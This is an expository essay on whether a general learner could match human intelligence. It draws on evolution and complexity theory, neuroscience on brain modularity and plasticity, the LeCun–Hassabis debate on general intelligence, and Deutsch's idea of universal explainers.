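If human minds are physical, evolution has already produced them, which is a reason to doubt that producing one is intractable. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks a physical process couldn't feasibly produce human-level language if P ≠ NP must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds it more reasonable to doubt the standard view that P ≠ NP, since at least a few experts already do.

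Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests a simpler response, which is to deny that producing a human mind is intractable. NP-hardness concerns whether a method can solve every case of a problem efficiently as the cases get larger, whereas evolution needed to succeed in only one case.

The June 2026 post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while encryption remains secure. This makes sense if many useful tasks are much easier than the worst cases, since cryptographers deliberately choose hard problems.

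It wouldn't help a sceptic to say that evolution did the hard calculations in advance and built the results into the brain. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford suggested something like this to explain how people can behave almost optimally without calculating what is optimal. In their 2014 paper, van Rooij and colleagues reject it as a way around intractability. Their rejection is reasonable because evolution is also a physical process and had only a few billion years.

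The argument from evolution has limits, however. Evolution produced the human mind through variation and selection across vast numbers of organisms, without any examples of human behaviour to learn from. Its success suggests that a search on the scale of a planet can find a human mind, but engineers may not be able to run a search that large.

The more serious objection is that we would see evolution succeed on our own planet even if success were extremely rare. Suppose a universe has 10²² suitable planets, and intelligent life evolves on one in every 10²⁰ of them. About 100 planets will then have intelligent inhabitants, all of whom will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, just as they would if the odds were one in ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman examined this selection effect in 2012.

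How much the effect matters depends partly on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. On one view, our existence favours theories with more observers, and so favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily. On a rival view, it doesn't favour theories with more observers, so it is much weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses can learn and solve problems, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses had stayed simple, so octopus intelligence suggests that evolving a fairly flexible learner isn't astronomically difficult once animals have nervous systems. It is much weaker evidence about language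 or mathematics, which no other species has developed to a level close to ours.

Children provide further evidence. More than 100 million are born every year, and nearly all learn to behave like people within a few years, from a limited number of examples. The selection effect may make us underestimate how hard it was for evolution to find the brain they start with, but not how hard it is to learn from that starting point.

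## Is the human brain a set of modules or one general learner?

If children's genes supply little more than a way of learning, every child is a working example of the general learner that step 3 of the universality argument requires. But children are poor evidence of what such a learner can do if their genes supply a specialised module for each ability, such as talking or recognising faces.

### Fodor's modules

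In 1983 Fodor gave modules nine typical features. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists them, a module:

- deals with only one kind of input, such as speech (domain specificity)
- runs whether or not the person wants it to
- gives the rest of the mind its results, but few of its intermediate steps
- works fast
- ignores most of what the person knows (informational encapsulation)
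- produces fairly simple, "shallow" outputs
- runs on dedicated brain circuits
- breaks down in characteristic ways
- develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

Fodor considered encapsulation the most important property of a module. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after a person measures them, because the visual system doesn't use the measurement.

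Fodor held that perception and language depend on modules, but that reasoning, planning and deciding do not, because any belief might be relevant to them. So even on his view, a large part of the mind is general.

### Massive modularity

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby think that modules carry out most of the mind's other functions too. *The psychological foundations of culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) describes the mind as a collection of mechanisms that evolved to solve problems our ancestors kept facing, such as choosing a mate, learning a language and cooperating. These mechanisms are modules in a looser sense than Fodor's. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) defends this sense, in which a mechanism is a module if it is specialised for some function, even if it is neither automatic nor encapsulated.

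Their strongest reason is that a general learner would face too many possibilities to act in time. Suppose an animal that meets a predator has ten possible actions at each of the next 12 moments. That makes 10¹² plans, and an animal that could assess a million plans a second would need more than 11 days to assess them all. A mechanism specialized for escaping predators might consider only running, hiding and freezing. That leaves 531,441 plans, which the animal could assess in about half a second.

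They also doubt that a general learner would pursue the right goals. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an animal can't observe within its own lifetime what does. Cosmides and Tooby's *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) gives the example of sexual jealousy, which may have evolved even if it makes nobody happier and does society no good. A learner that pursued its own well-being might never acquire it.

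These are good arguments against a learner that starts out blank, but that learner would fail anyway, because all learning needs an inductive bias. A learner can have useful biases and innate rewards without a separate mechanism for each problem. The philosopher Richard Samuels's *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* describes an alternative "library model", in which general-purpose mechanisms draw on innate stores of knowledge about particular subjects. Knowing that predators are dangerous and that hiding helps would shorten the list of plans as well as a module would. Samuels concludes that the arguments from evolution give no reason to prefer modules to a library.

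Cosmides and Tooby list among their critics' points that evolutionary theory doesn't logically require specialised mechanisms, so researchers still have to do the experiments.

### The universal learning hypothesis

Jacob Cannell defended nearly the opposite view in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). On this view, which he called the universal learning hypothesis, people learn all their significant mental algorithms. The genome supplies only:

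- the machinery for learning and for reward, which is fairly complicated
- a rough initial architecture, which acts as an inductive bias
- a small library of simple circuits, comparable to a computer's operating system.

Cannell compares the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, to a set of general-purpose processors with much the same internal design. The function of each patch of cortex depends on the data it receives. Deeper structures called the basal ganglia learn to route information between the patches, so that the brain can combine them into new mental programs.

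A learner like this doesn't have to assess 10¹² plans either, because it has learned from experience which few are worth considering. A newborn has no experience to draw on, but adults keep human infants alive while they learn.

Both sides agree that an adult brain contains specialised regions. Brain scans that locate a face region in adults can't show which side is right, because a region can become specialised through learning, as parts of artificial networks do. A better test is to change what a brain experiences and see whether its regions change.

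### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

In the most famous test of this kind, researchers operated on one-day-old ferrets to redirect nerve fibres from the retina to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the primary auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally processes sound. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the results. When the ferrets had grown up, patches of this cortex responded to lines at particular angles and formed a map like the one in normal visual cortex. The connections within the cortex also came to resemble those of visual cortex, although the surgeons had never touched them.

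In a follow-up experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets identified lights correctly even when the normal visual relay on that side had been destroyed and they had to rely mostly on the rewired pathway. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting these lights but still detected sounds, so they had evidently been using that cortex to see the lights.

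In a follow-up reported in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur found that ferrets could distinguish striped patterns through the rewired auditory pathway, but with lower acuity than normal. Cannell suggests that the crude surgery may be to blame. Auditory cortex may also be less suited to processing visual input, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

### Echoes in visual cortex

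Some blind people find their way around by clicking with their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two blind men who could hike and play basketball this way. One lost his eyes at 13 months and the other lost his sight at 14 years. The researchers put small microphones in the men's ears and recorded their clicks as they stood outdoors in front of a tree, a car or a lamp post. They made control recordings with the same clicks and background noise but without the faint echoes.

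The echoes in these recordings increased activity in the blind men's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, but made no detectable difference in their auditory cortex. In two sighted men, the echoes made no difference anywhere in the brain.

Activity alone doesn't reveal what the visual cortex is doing. In sighted people, this region contains a map in which neighbouring points respond to neighbouring places in the field of view. Norman and Thaler (2019), in *Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex*, tested whether this map could also represent the locations of echoes. They played sounds from eight horizontal positions to five blind expert echolocators and to blind and sighted people without this skill. In three of the five experts, the layout of responses to echoes was significantly more like the visual map than in the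 other participants. The experts who were best at locating echoes had the most map-like layouts, though five people are too few to establish this firmly.

These experts had practised for years. In *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted beginners for ten weeks. The participants' accuracy at identifying a route from its echoes rose from 47% to 67%. On average, their primary visual cortex also responded more to echoes after training, with no significant difference between the blind and the sighted. But the effect was weak. Only 15 of the 26 participants showed an increase on the left side of the brain and 16 on the right, and people whose responses increased more did not improve more at the task.

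### New functions or old capacities?

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that experiments like these reveal capacities that the cortex already had. They count a region as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, carries out a computation that it doesn't carry out in a normal brain, and thereby affects behaviour. They reviewed the classic studies and concluded that none meets all three conditions.

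The ferrets come closest. But Makin and Krakauer point out that detecting a light is a very generic task, and the auditory cortex may have used the operation it normally applies to sounds. Visual and auditory cortex have similar basic circuits, and the original researchers suggested that both perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the surgeons had sent the signals to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure.

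In blind people, visual regions often serve the same function as in sighted people but take their input from another sense. For example, a region that responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel the shape of a hand. Some of these regions also respond weakly to touch or sound in sighted people, so blindness may only strengthen existing connections. The ten-week training study partly fits this view, since echoes came to activate visual cortex in sighted people as well.

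Deaf cats show a similar pattern. Researchers used cooling to temporarily switch off an auditory region that normally helps to locate sounds. Deaf cats then almost lost the ability to locate lights on one side, but hearing cats did not. Cooling the deaf cats' primary auditory cortex had no such effect, and cooling a visual region removed the ability in both groups. So the auditory region that helped with vision already dealt with location, and it couldn't replace visual cortex.

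Makin and Krakauer also describe children who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age 12. These children had some sight immediately afterward, and some visual illusions fooled them. This would be surprising if touch and hearing had completely taken over their visual cortex.

The best reply comes from abilities that have little to do with seeing. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that the three requirements are reasonable, but doubt that strengthening old connections can explain all the evidence. In people blind from birth, visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar and to harder mathematical problems. Those with stronger responses also do better on grammar tests. These findings are hard to explain as ordinary visual processing with a different input.

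Makin and Krakauer answer that studies of such complex tasks leave many other explanations open. For example, a harder sentence might demand more attention. The evidence also doesn't suggest that cortex without its usual input can take on every kind of task. *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex* (Duymuş, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found that visual cortex in blind people becomes active in many demanding tasks, but auditory cortex in deaf people does not.

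Cannell called the ferret and echolocation results decisive against innate modules in the cortex, which now looks too strong. But Makin and Krakauer's explanation doesn't support the modules Cosmides and Tooby proposed. If auditory cortex can detect lights because it applies a generic operation to any input, that operation isn't specialised for sound. Makin and Krakauer's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that every region of cortex can learn everything. A general learner doesn't need that, because a brain could acquire almost any ability even if each region could learn only some of the parts.

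### Monkeys that never saw a face

Faces are a harder test, because they matter so much to social animals that a built-in module for them could well have evolved. Adult monkeys have "face patches", small brain regions that respond more to faces than to other objects and are in much the same places in every animal.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques that never saw a face. Human carers wore welders' masks and played with them several times a day. A curtain hid the other monkeys, though the three could hear and smell them. They also had colourful toys and furry surrogates that moved. The researchers compared the three macaques' brain scans with those of four monkeys that had grown up seeing faces.

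By 200 days of age, the ordinary monkeys all had clear face patches. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent or no responses specific to faces, either in the usual face patch locations or elsewhere. The rest of their visual system looked normal, with patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, though their hand patches were somewhat larger than those of the ordinary monkeys. They also preferred to look at hands, whereas ordinary monkeys preferred faces even before their face patches had formed.

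Arcaro and colleagues found no face patches when they scanned ordinary newborn monkeys. This makes it more likely that experience creates the patches than that monkeys are born with a face circuit that deteriorates without use. The researchers still allow for the second possibility when they say that experience is necessary for the formation "or maintenance" of face patches.

Experience can also create specialized brain regions for things too recent to have influenced the brain's evolution. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that young monkeys trained to tell human symbols apart developed regions for those symbols. People who can read have a region for text, and people who played the video game Pokémon a great deal as children have one for its characters.

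These learned regions also appear in consistent places, which needs an explanation if nothing about them is innate. Arcaro and Livingstone propose that monkeys and humans are born with general maps of visual space. The parts of the map for the centre of vision respond best to small, curved shapes. Monkeys look straight at faces, which are full of curves, so face patches form in those parts. Scenes fill the edges of vision and have more long, straight lines, so scene patches form in other parts of the map.

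The 2025 review *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* finds only fairly weak evidence that simple visual features explain these regions. But it treats the results from the face-deprived monkeys as the best evidence that the maps matter during development.

Findings from people blind from birth are a bigger problem for this explanation. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that when these people felt 3D-printed faces, they had face-specific responses in the same part of the brain as sighted people. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, found a similar response on the left side of the brain after teaching blind people to recognise simple faces that a device had turned into sounds. Looking at faces therefore can't be what puts the region in its usual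 place. The region may still need some experience of faces, since blind people may have learned about them by touch. Connections to other parts of the brain, laid down before birth, may help determine where it forms.

Studies of babies also suggest that specialized brain regions need very little experience to develop. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* cites scanning studies that found face-specific responses from two months of age, though it warns that one of them used only 18 video clips of eight children. According to *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy*, regions that process scenes appear before babies can crawl and need no more than a few weeks of passive watching.

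The tendency to look at faces may even be innate. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after growing up without them for several months, which conflicts with what Arcaro and colleagues saw in their three monkeys. A crude circuit that draws attention to face-like patterns would be compatible with Cannell's hypothesis, because it would fit in his small library. The circuit would make the animal look at faces more often, and the animal would develop its other face-processing abilities by learning from what it saw.

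### Objections to a universal learner

Readers of Cannell's essay raised three objections. The first was that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, and even across species. One might expect a general learner's layout to vary from person to person, because when engineers train an artificial network several times from different random starting weights, the same unit usually ends up with a different role each time.

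Cannell answered that brains don't start with random wiring. The visual cortex becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and other functions develop where the connections suit them best. The monkeys raised without seeing faces support this answer, since their other patches formed in the usual places around the missing face patch. But in giving this answer, Cannell also concedes that genes fix much of the brain's wiring.

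The second objection was that brain damage can cause lasting and very specific losses. Some people can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise other things. Cannell replied that this would happen on either theory, because destroying the hardware also destroys whatever program it had learned. He added that people often recover from strokes by relearning.

This explains why the loss is specific better than it explains why the loss is permanent. If cortex is general-purpose, a healthy region should eventually be able to take over the damaged region's job, especially in a baby. Makin and Krakauer report that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often recover poorly, and most have lifelong disabilities. Language sometimes recovers well, but it moves to the matching regions on the right side of the brain, which already play a part in language in healthy people. So damage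 is better evidence that regions differ than Cannell allowed, though it isn't evidence that they contain innate programs.

The third objection was that many animals are competent almost from birth. A foal can walk, run and follow its mother within hours, before it has had time to learn much. Cannell replied that the brainstem, an evolutionarily old part of the brain, supplies innate circuits for movement, and that animals with small brains or short lives rely more on these circuits. Removing the cortex affects a rabbit's movements much less than a large primate's.

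Cannell's critic pointed out that horses have large brains and long lives, so Cannell's rule doesn't explain very well why a foal can walk soon after birth. Cannell can attribute this to innate circuits, but walking over rough ground isn't very simple. The more abilities he has to attribute to innate circuits, the less his hypothesis differs from the view that the brain is a set of modules.

### Can the genome hold the modules?

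Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to specify much of the brain in detail. He gives the numbers of neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) but not the size of the genome. Its size in bits is twice its length in letters, because DNA has four letters and each one therefore carries two bits.

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Letters in the human genome | 3.1 billion |
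| Information in the genome, at 2 bits per letter | 6.2 billion bits (775 megabytes) |
| Neurons in the brain | 100 billion |
| Synapses in the brain | 100 trillion |
| Bits needed to pick out one neuron from 100 billion | 37 |
| Bits needed to list one target neuron for every synapse | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

A complete list of the human brain's connections would be about 600,000 times as large as the genome, even without the strength of each synapse. The genome has one bit for every 16,000 synapses, and it must also encode the liver, the bones and the chemistry of every cell. So a person can't inherit such a list, although a worm with a few hundred neurons could.

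The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts this arithmetic but draws a different conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that genes can encode rules for wiring a brain, and that a short rule can specify a huge number of connections. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Cannell makes the same point about the primary visual cortex, whose 200 million neurons may take no more information to describe than a much smaller region. Cannell takes this as a reason to expect simple, general circuits, while Zador thinks such rules can also encode sophisticated behaviour. Spiders, for instance, hunt without being taught, even though the instructions for wiring their brains have to pass through the same genomic bottleneck.

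In 2024 Zador and colleagues tested the idea with artificial neural networks. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude, then used the compressed description to set the weights of new ones. Before any training, the new networks sometimes performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. A compact description can preserve much of an ability, at least in these networks.

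The genome also has more room for modules than the comparison with synapses suggests. Suppose that 1% of it, or 62 million bits, described 1,000 mental modules. Each module would get 62,000 bits, enough for 7,750 characters of computer code. A program that long can do a lot, but nobody knows whether a good face recogniser could be that short, or whether genes can describe circuits as efficiently as a programming language describes programs.

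The genome argument is much stronger against innate knowledge that has no short description. No wiring rule could generate the tens of thousands of arbitrary pairings between sounds and meanings in a language. The argument therefore shows that most of the detail in an adult brain comes from experience or chance, but it can't show that the basic methods for seeing, speaking or reasoning are learned.

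### If the modules are innate

Overall, the evidence favours the view that most of the brain's specialised regions develop through learning, though innate factors strongly influence where they form, what the brain attends to and what it finds rewarding. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right that children are born with a complete module for recognising faces, evolution must have found that module through variation and selection, a process that isn't specialised for faces. That process took millions of years and the deaths of many ancestral animals, and children now inherit the result without having to learn it.

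Even if the human brain were a set of innate modules, that wouldn't rule out a general learner acquiring the same functions. A calculator that learned multiplication from examples gives the same products as one with multiplication built into its circuits. A learner without the innate module would have more to learn, so it might match people's output long before it could do so with comparable resources.

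If the brain turned out to be one general learner, that would show that such a learner is physically possible and needs no more experience than one childhood provides. Today's artificial networks might still learn differently or be unable to do as well.

Innate modules are an objection to the universality argument only if a learner can't get the information that evolution used. A learner can pick up what a module does without repeating the evolutionary search that produced it, if the data contain enough evidence of it. For example, no learner can watch thousands of generations to see which feelings led to more descendants, but people who feel jealousy have described it in novels, letters and court records, which a learner can study. Balance is harder to learn this way, because people almost never write down how they keep it.

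## Are human beings themselves general?

People learn to read, do algebra and fly aircraft, although nobody did any of these things while the human brain was evolving. In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether this makes human intelligence general.

LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In the passages The Decoder quotes, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory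 and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models, which are large networks trained on very varied data, are "approximate Turing Machines".

LeCun agreed on X that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing complete, but said the real issue is efficiency, because such a person would be far too slow at most computations. Part of his objection is to the word "general". In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said Meta preferred the name "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is quite specialised.

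The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Neither thinks a brain can do everything well with limited resources, and both accept that a person could execute any program by hand. But Hassabis claimed more than LeCun conceded, because he was talking about learning, which is step 3 of the universality argument. A person's ability to follow rules doesn't establish that step, since Turing's clerk, with a book of rules and enough paper, can carry out any computation without learning anything about its purpose.

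LeCun's view doesn't weaken the argument's conclusion either. If people are specialised, a machine has fewer human abilities to match, so step 4 becomes easier. His view only makes it harder to cite the human brain as proof that a single learner can acquire any ability at all.

### Chess

LeCun's main example was chess. "We suck" at it, he said, because playing well by brute force means exploring a tree of possible continuations, and people lack the speed and memory to do that. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so there are about 30⁶, or 729 million, ways to play the next six moves, counting both sides. Examining one of these every second without stopping would take a person 23 years, while a computer that examined ten million a second would finish in 73 seconds.

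Hassabis found it more remarkable that people could invent chess, along with science and the Boeing 747. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history, doesn't play perfectly, because his memory and his time for each move are limited. But Hassabis thought it incredible that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well.

LeCun's example is about how much a person can do with limited resources, while Hassabis's is about how many different things people can learn to do. Chess is also fairly weak evidence that people are specialised, because they are slow at any long, exact calculation, whether for chess, weather forecasting or payroll. The example mostly shows a general lack of speed and memory.

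### Counting the tasks a brain could do

LeCun also offered a mathematical argument. Suppose each fibre in the optic nerve is either on or off, and a visual task consists of answering yes or no to each possible pattern of signals. Three fibres have 2³ = 8 possible patterns. A task assigns one of two answers to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. One eye has about a million fibres, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power of the number of patterns.

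A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each takes 32 bits to describe, all of them take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so they have at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different settings. A brain with a given setting performs one visual task, so human brains can perform at most that many, a vanishingly small share of all possible visual tasks. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (AI Podcast Clips, *Yann LeCun*), LeCun used a shorter version of this count to conclude that "we are ridiculously specialized".

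The arithmetic is right, but every other physical system fails the same test. To be capable of any task at all on a black-and-white picture, a system needs at least one bit for every possible picture. This limits it to very small pictures:

| System | Bits it can store | Largest square picture for which it could hold any task |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with one terabyte of storage | 8 × 10¹² | 6 × 6 pixels |
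| Human brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 7 pixels |
| Anything the size of a human head, at the limit from black hole physics | 10⁶⁸ | 15 × 15 pixels |
| The observable universe, with one bit per atom | 10⁸⁰ | 16 × 16 pixels |

A million nerve fibres correspond to a picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels. By this standard, a computer made from every atom in the observable universe would also be extremely specialised.

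The tasks that people cannot do are also hardly worth doing. Nearly all of them are patternless, like the functions in the no-free-lunch theorem, so nobody could state such a task or grade an attempt at it.

LeCun thinks we overlook what we are missing because we can't imagine it. He compares what we miss to heat. A physicist describes a gas by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and calls everything else about the molecules entropy. LeCun said that their motion might have a very strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive. He also drew a comparison to Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, under which every string of bits is random except the ones that somebody can actually write down.

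The comparison to Kolmogorov complexity weakens LeCun's count. If the missing tasks are random, they contain no structure to perceive. Any that have structure have short descriptions, and the count doesn't show how many such tasks people can learn. Some structured tasks are certainly beyond us, such as learning a good cipher from examples, even though a short program computes it, but no known machine could do that either. LeCun therefore needs a structured task that some other learner could master but a human brain couldn't.

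### A scrambled eye

In the same interview, LeCun imagined cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently shuffles its million fibres. He is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if this happened in infancy. Signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive at distant places in the cortex, and neurons there mostly connect to others nearby.

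This is a much better argument than the count, because the shuffled task has a fairly short description. A list of where each fibre went takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, and a computer with the list could unscramble the picture almost instantly. Even without the list, a program could probably reconstruct much of the layout from experience. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so fibres whose signals tend to change together probably carry neighbouring parts of the picture.

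Nobody has done the experiment, but LeCun's prediction is plausible. If he is right, human vision has an inductive bias like that of a convolutional network, which works well on photographs and badly on shuffled pixels. That would limit what the visual cortex can learn, though not necessarily what a person can do. Engineers who had never seen normally could still work out what had happened to their eyes and build a device to reverse it.

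### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026 Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues published a fuller case. They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as plan, think abstractly and find their way around. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because anyone who gives them defines generality by the things people do and then observes that people are good at those things.

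They use Carlsen to answer the second reason. He has adapted to chess about as well as a person can, yet it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do at a level people can't reach. (Some blind people do learn it to a useful level.)

Goldfeder and colleagues also respond to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis. They say they aren't confusing general with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment. They take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete. LeCun's concession on X doesn't contradict this, because he was describing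 a person with unlimited paper. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even if brains are approximately Turing complete, finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

This is a good answer if "general" describes what a person can do in a lifetime, but it doesn't refute Hassabis, who explicitly assumed enough time, memory and data. The "sliver" also comes from comparing what people can do with the space of all possible functions, so it has the same weakness as LeCun's count.

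The paper's practical aim is to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's goal. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the existing definitions of AGI. Hassabis has defined it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that people can. They consider this inconsistent because a definition limited to human tasks isn't general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, achieving goals in a wide range of environments, covers every computable environment, and no system with finite resources could do well in all of them. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work, and testing a system on that would take an endless and growing list of benchmarks.

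Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can learn to surpass people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They leave open what makes a task useful.

They expect specialists to do best. A system that spreads finite energy over endlessly many tasks has almost none for each, and training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for its capacity. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded by concentrating on a single problem. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry would do as well, unless it developed specialised parts.

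Even if they are right, this isn't an objection to a general learner in the universality argument's sense, because a single learning procedure can produce many specialists. Their goal goes further than the argument's conclusion, since a machine that could learn to surpass people at every human task would match every cognitive module in the process. If LeCun built the machine he wants, it would prove step 4 true, even though he rejects the word "general".

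Speed of learning is a useful measure, but it needs to be corrected for what the system already knows. A network that had studied a million chess games would seem to learn chess instantly. The definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 makes this correction by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this definition the closest to their own.

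Other researchers see no problem with calling people general. In a passage in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we can recognise clear cases without an exact boundary. Humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however well it calculates. Most people use the word this way. This usage is a little circular, as LeCun complains, but that is a problem only if someone infers from it that people can learn everything.

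### Universal explainers

David Deutsch does draw that inference, or something close to it. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand explanations of anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person". In his view, an alien or an AGI might think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't have an idea that we could never understand.

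The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Deutsch about this view (*David Deutsch*, 2022). Deutsch began by saying that the brain's hardware is Turing complete, so only its speed and memory limit which programs it can run. He added that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Patel's listeners might wonder whether some thoughts need special hardware, such as a part of the brain for love or for mathematical insight. Deutsch replied that any such part is connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job. A person born without the part for love could then feel it by having the device fitted.

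The other half of Deutsch's case concerns software. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks aliens might understand things that we can't, just as we understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch admits no experiment could refute his view. But he argues that anyone who thinks a problem is beyond us should explain why, as mathematicians can when they prove that a statement is undecidable. Without such an explanation, he argues, one could just as well suppose that a robot with a few minutes of prepared remarks had replaced Patel.

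This is a fair reason not to assume limits, but it isn't evidence that there are none. The hardware half of the argument also supports less than it seems to. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if its neurons were rearranged in enough detail. If he is right, apes have universal hardware and still can't explain anything, so people's ability to explain things must come from their software. The universality of brains gives no reason to think that this software has no gaps.

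Patel objected, citing a literacy survey that put 21 to 24% of Americans at the lowest level. By his description, people at that level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could unless they had brain damage, which he thought couldn't be true of so many people. He compared them to people from another culture, who have a great deal to learn besides the language. His own relatives had emigrated and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel found it strange that people with low literacy would also happen to choose worse-paid jobs and lower test scores, and thought it simpler to suppose they had less cognitive ability.

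Patel then pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that twins might share some unidentified feature that parents unconsciously respond to in the same way. This answer is weak because it relies on an unknown cause that would have to work reliably in many different families. Deutsch may not have needed it, since his theory allows people to differ in speed and memory, and they could inherit those differences. But if someone would need 200 years to learn quantum computing, being able to learn it in principle would be of little use to them.

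Another objection concerned animals. A cat may work out that it can open a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. Patel took this as a limited form of creativity, which suggested that human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch thought the cat was running a very sophisticated inherited program, the kind that lets a wolf chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. Cats can't tell stories or form explanations, and he didn't regard their behaviour as a lesser degree of human creativity.

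Both descriptions fit what the cat does. Deutsch needs a sharp line between creatures that can explain and creatures that can't, because if that ability comes in degrees, people might have more of it than cats and less than something else. He offers little evidence for the line apart from the large gap between people and other animals. In the essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, Patel called the hypothesis of universal explainers incorrect.

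### Following a machine by hand

Deutsch sets aside limits of speed and memory as merely practical. To see how large these limits are, suppose a clerk simulates a language model on paper, doing one multiplication or addition a second, ten hours a day, every day for 40 years. The clerk would complete about 5 × 10⁸ operations.

A model with 10¹¹ parameters (its weights and similar numbers) needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, because it multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total. At the clerk's speed, the work grows like this:

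| Text produced | Operations | Working lives |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 400 |
| A sentence of 20 tokens | 4 × 10¹² | 8,000 |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 400,000 |

The clerk would also need a written copy of the parameters, which would fill 50 million pages at 2,000 parameters per page. Eight billion people working together perfectly could produce one token every 25 seconds. So LeCun's person with unlimited paper is Turing complete only if they also have an unlimited lifespan or a great many helpers.

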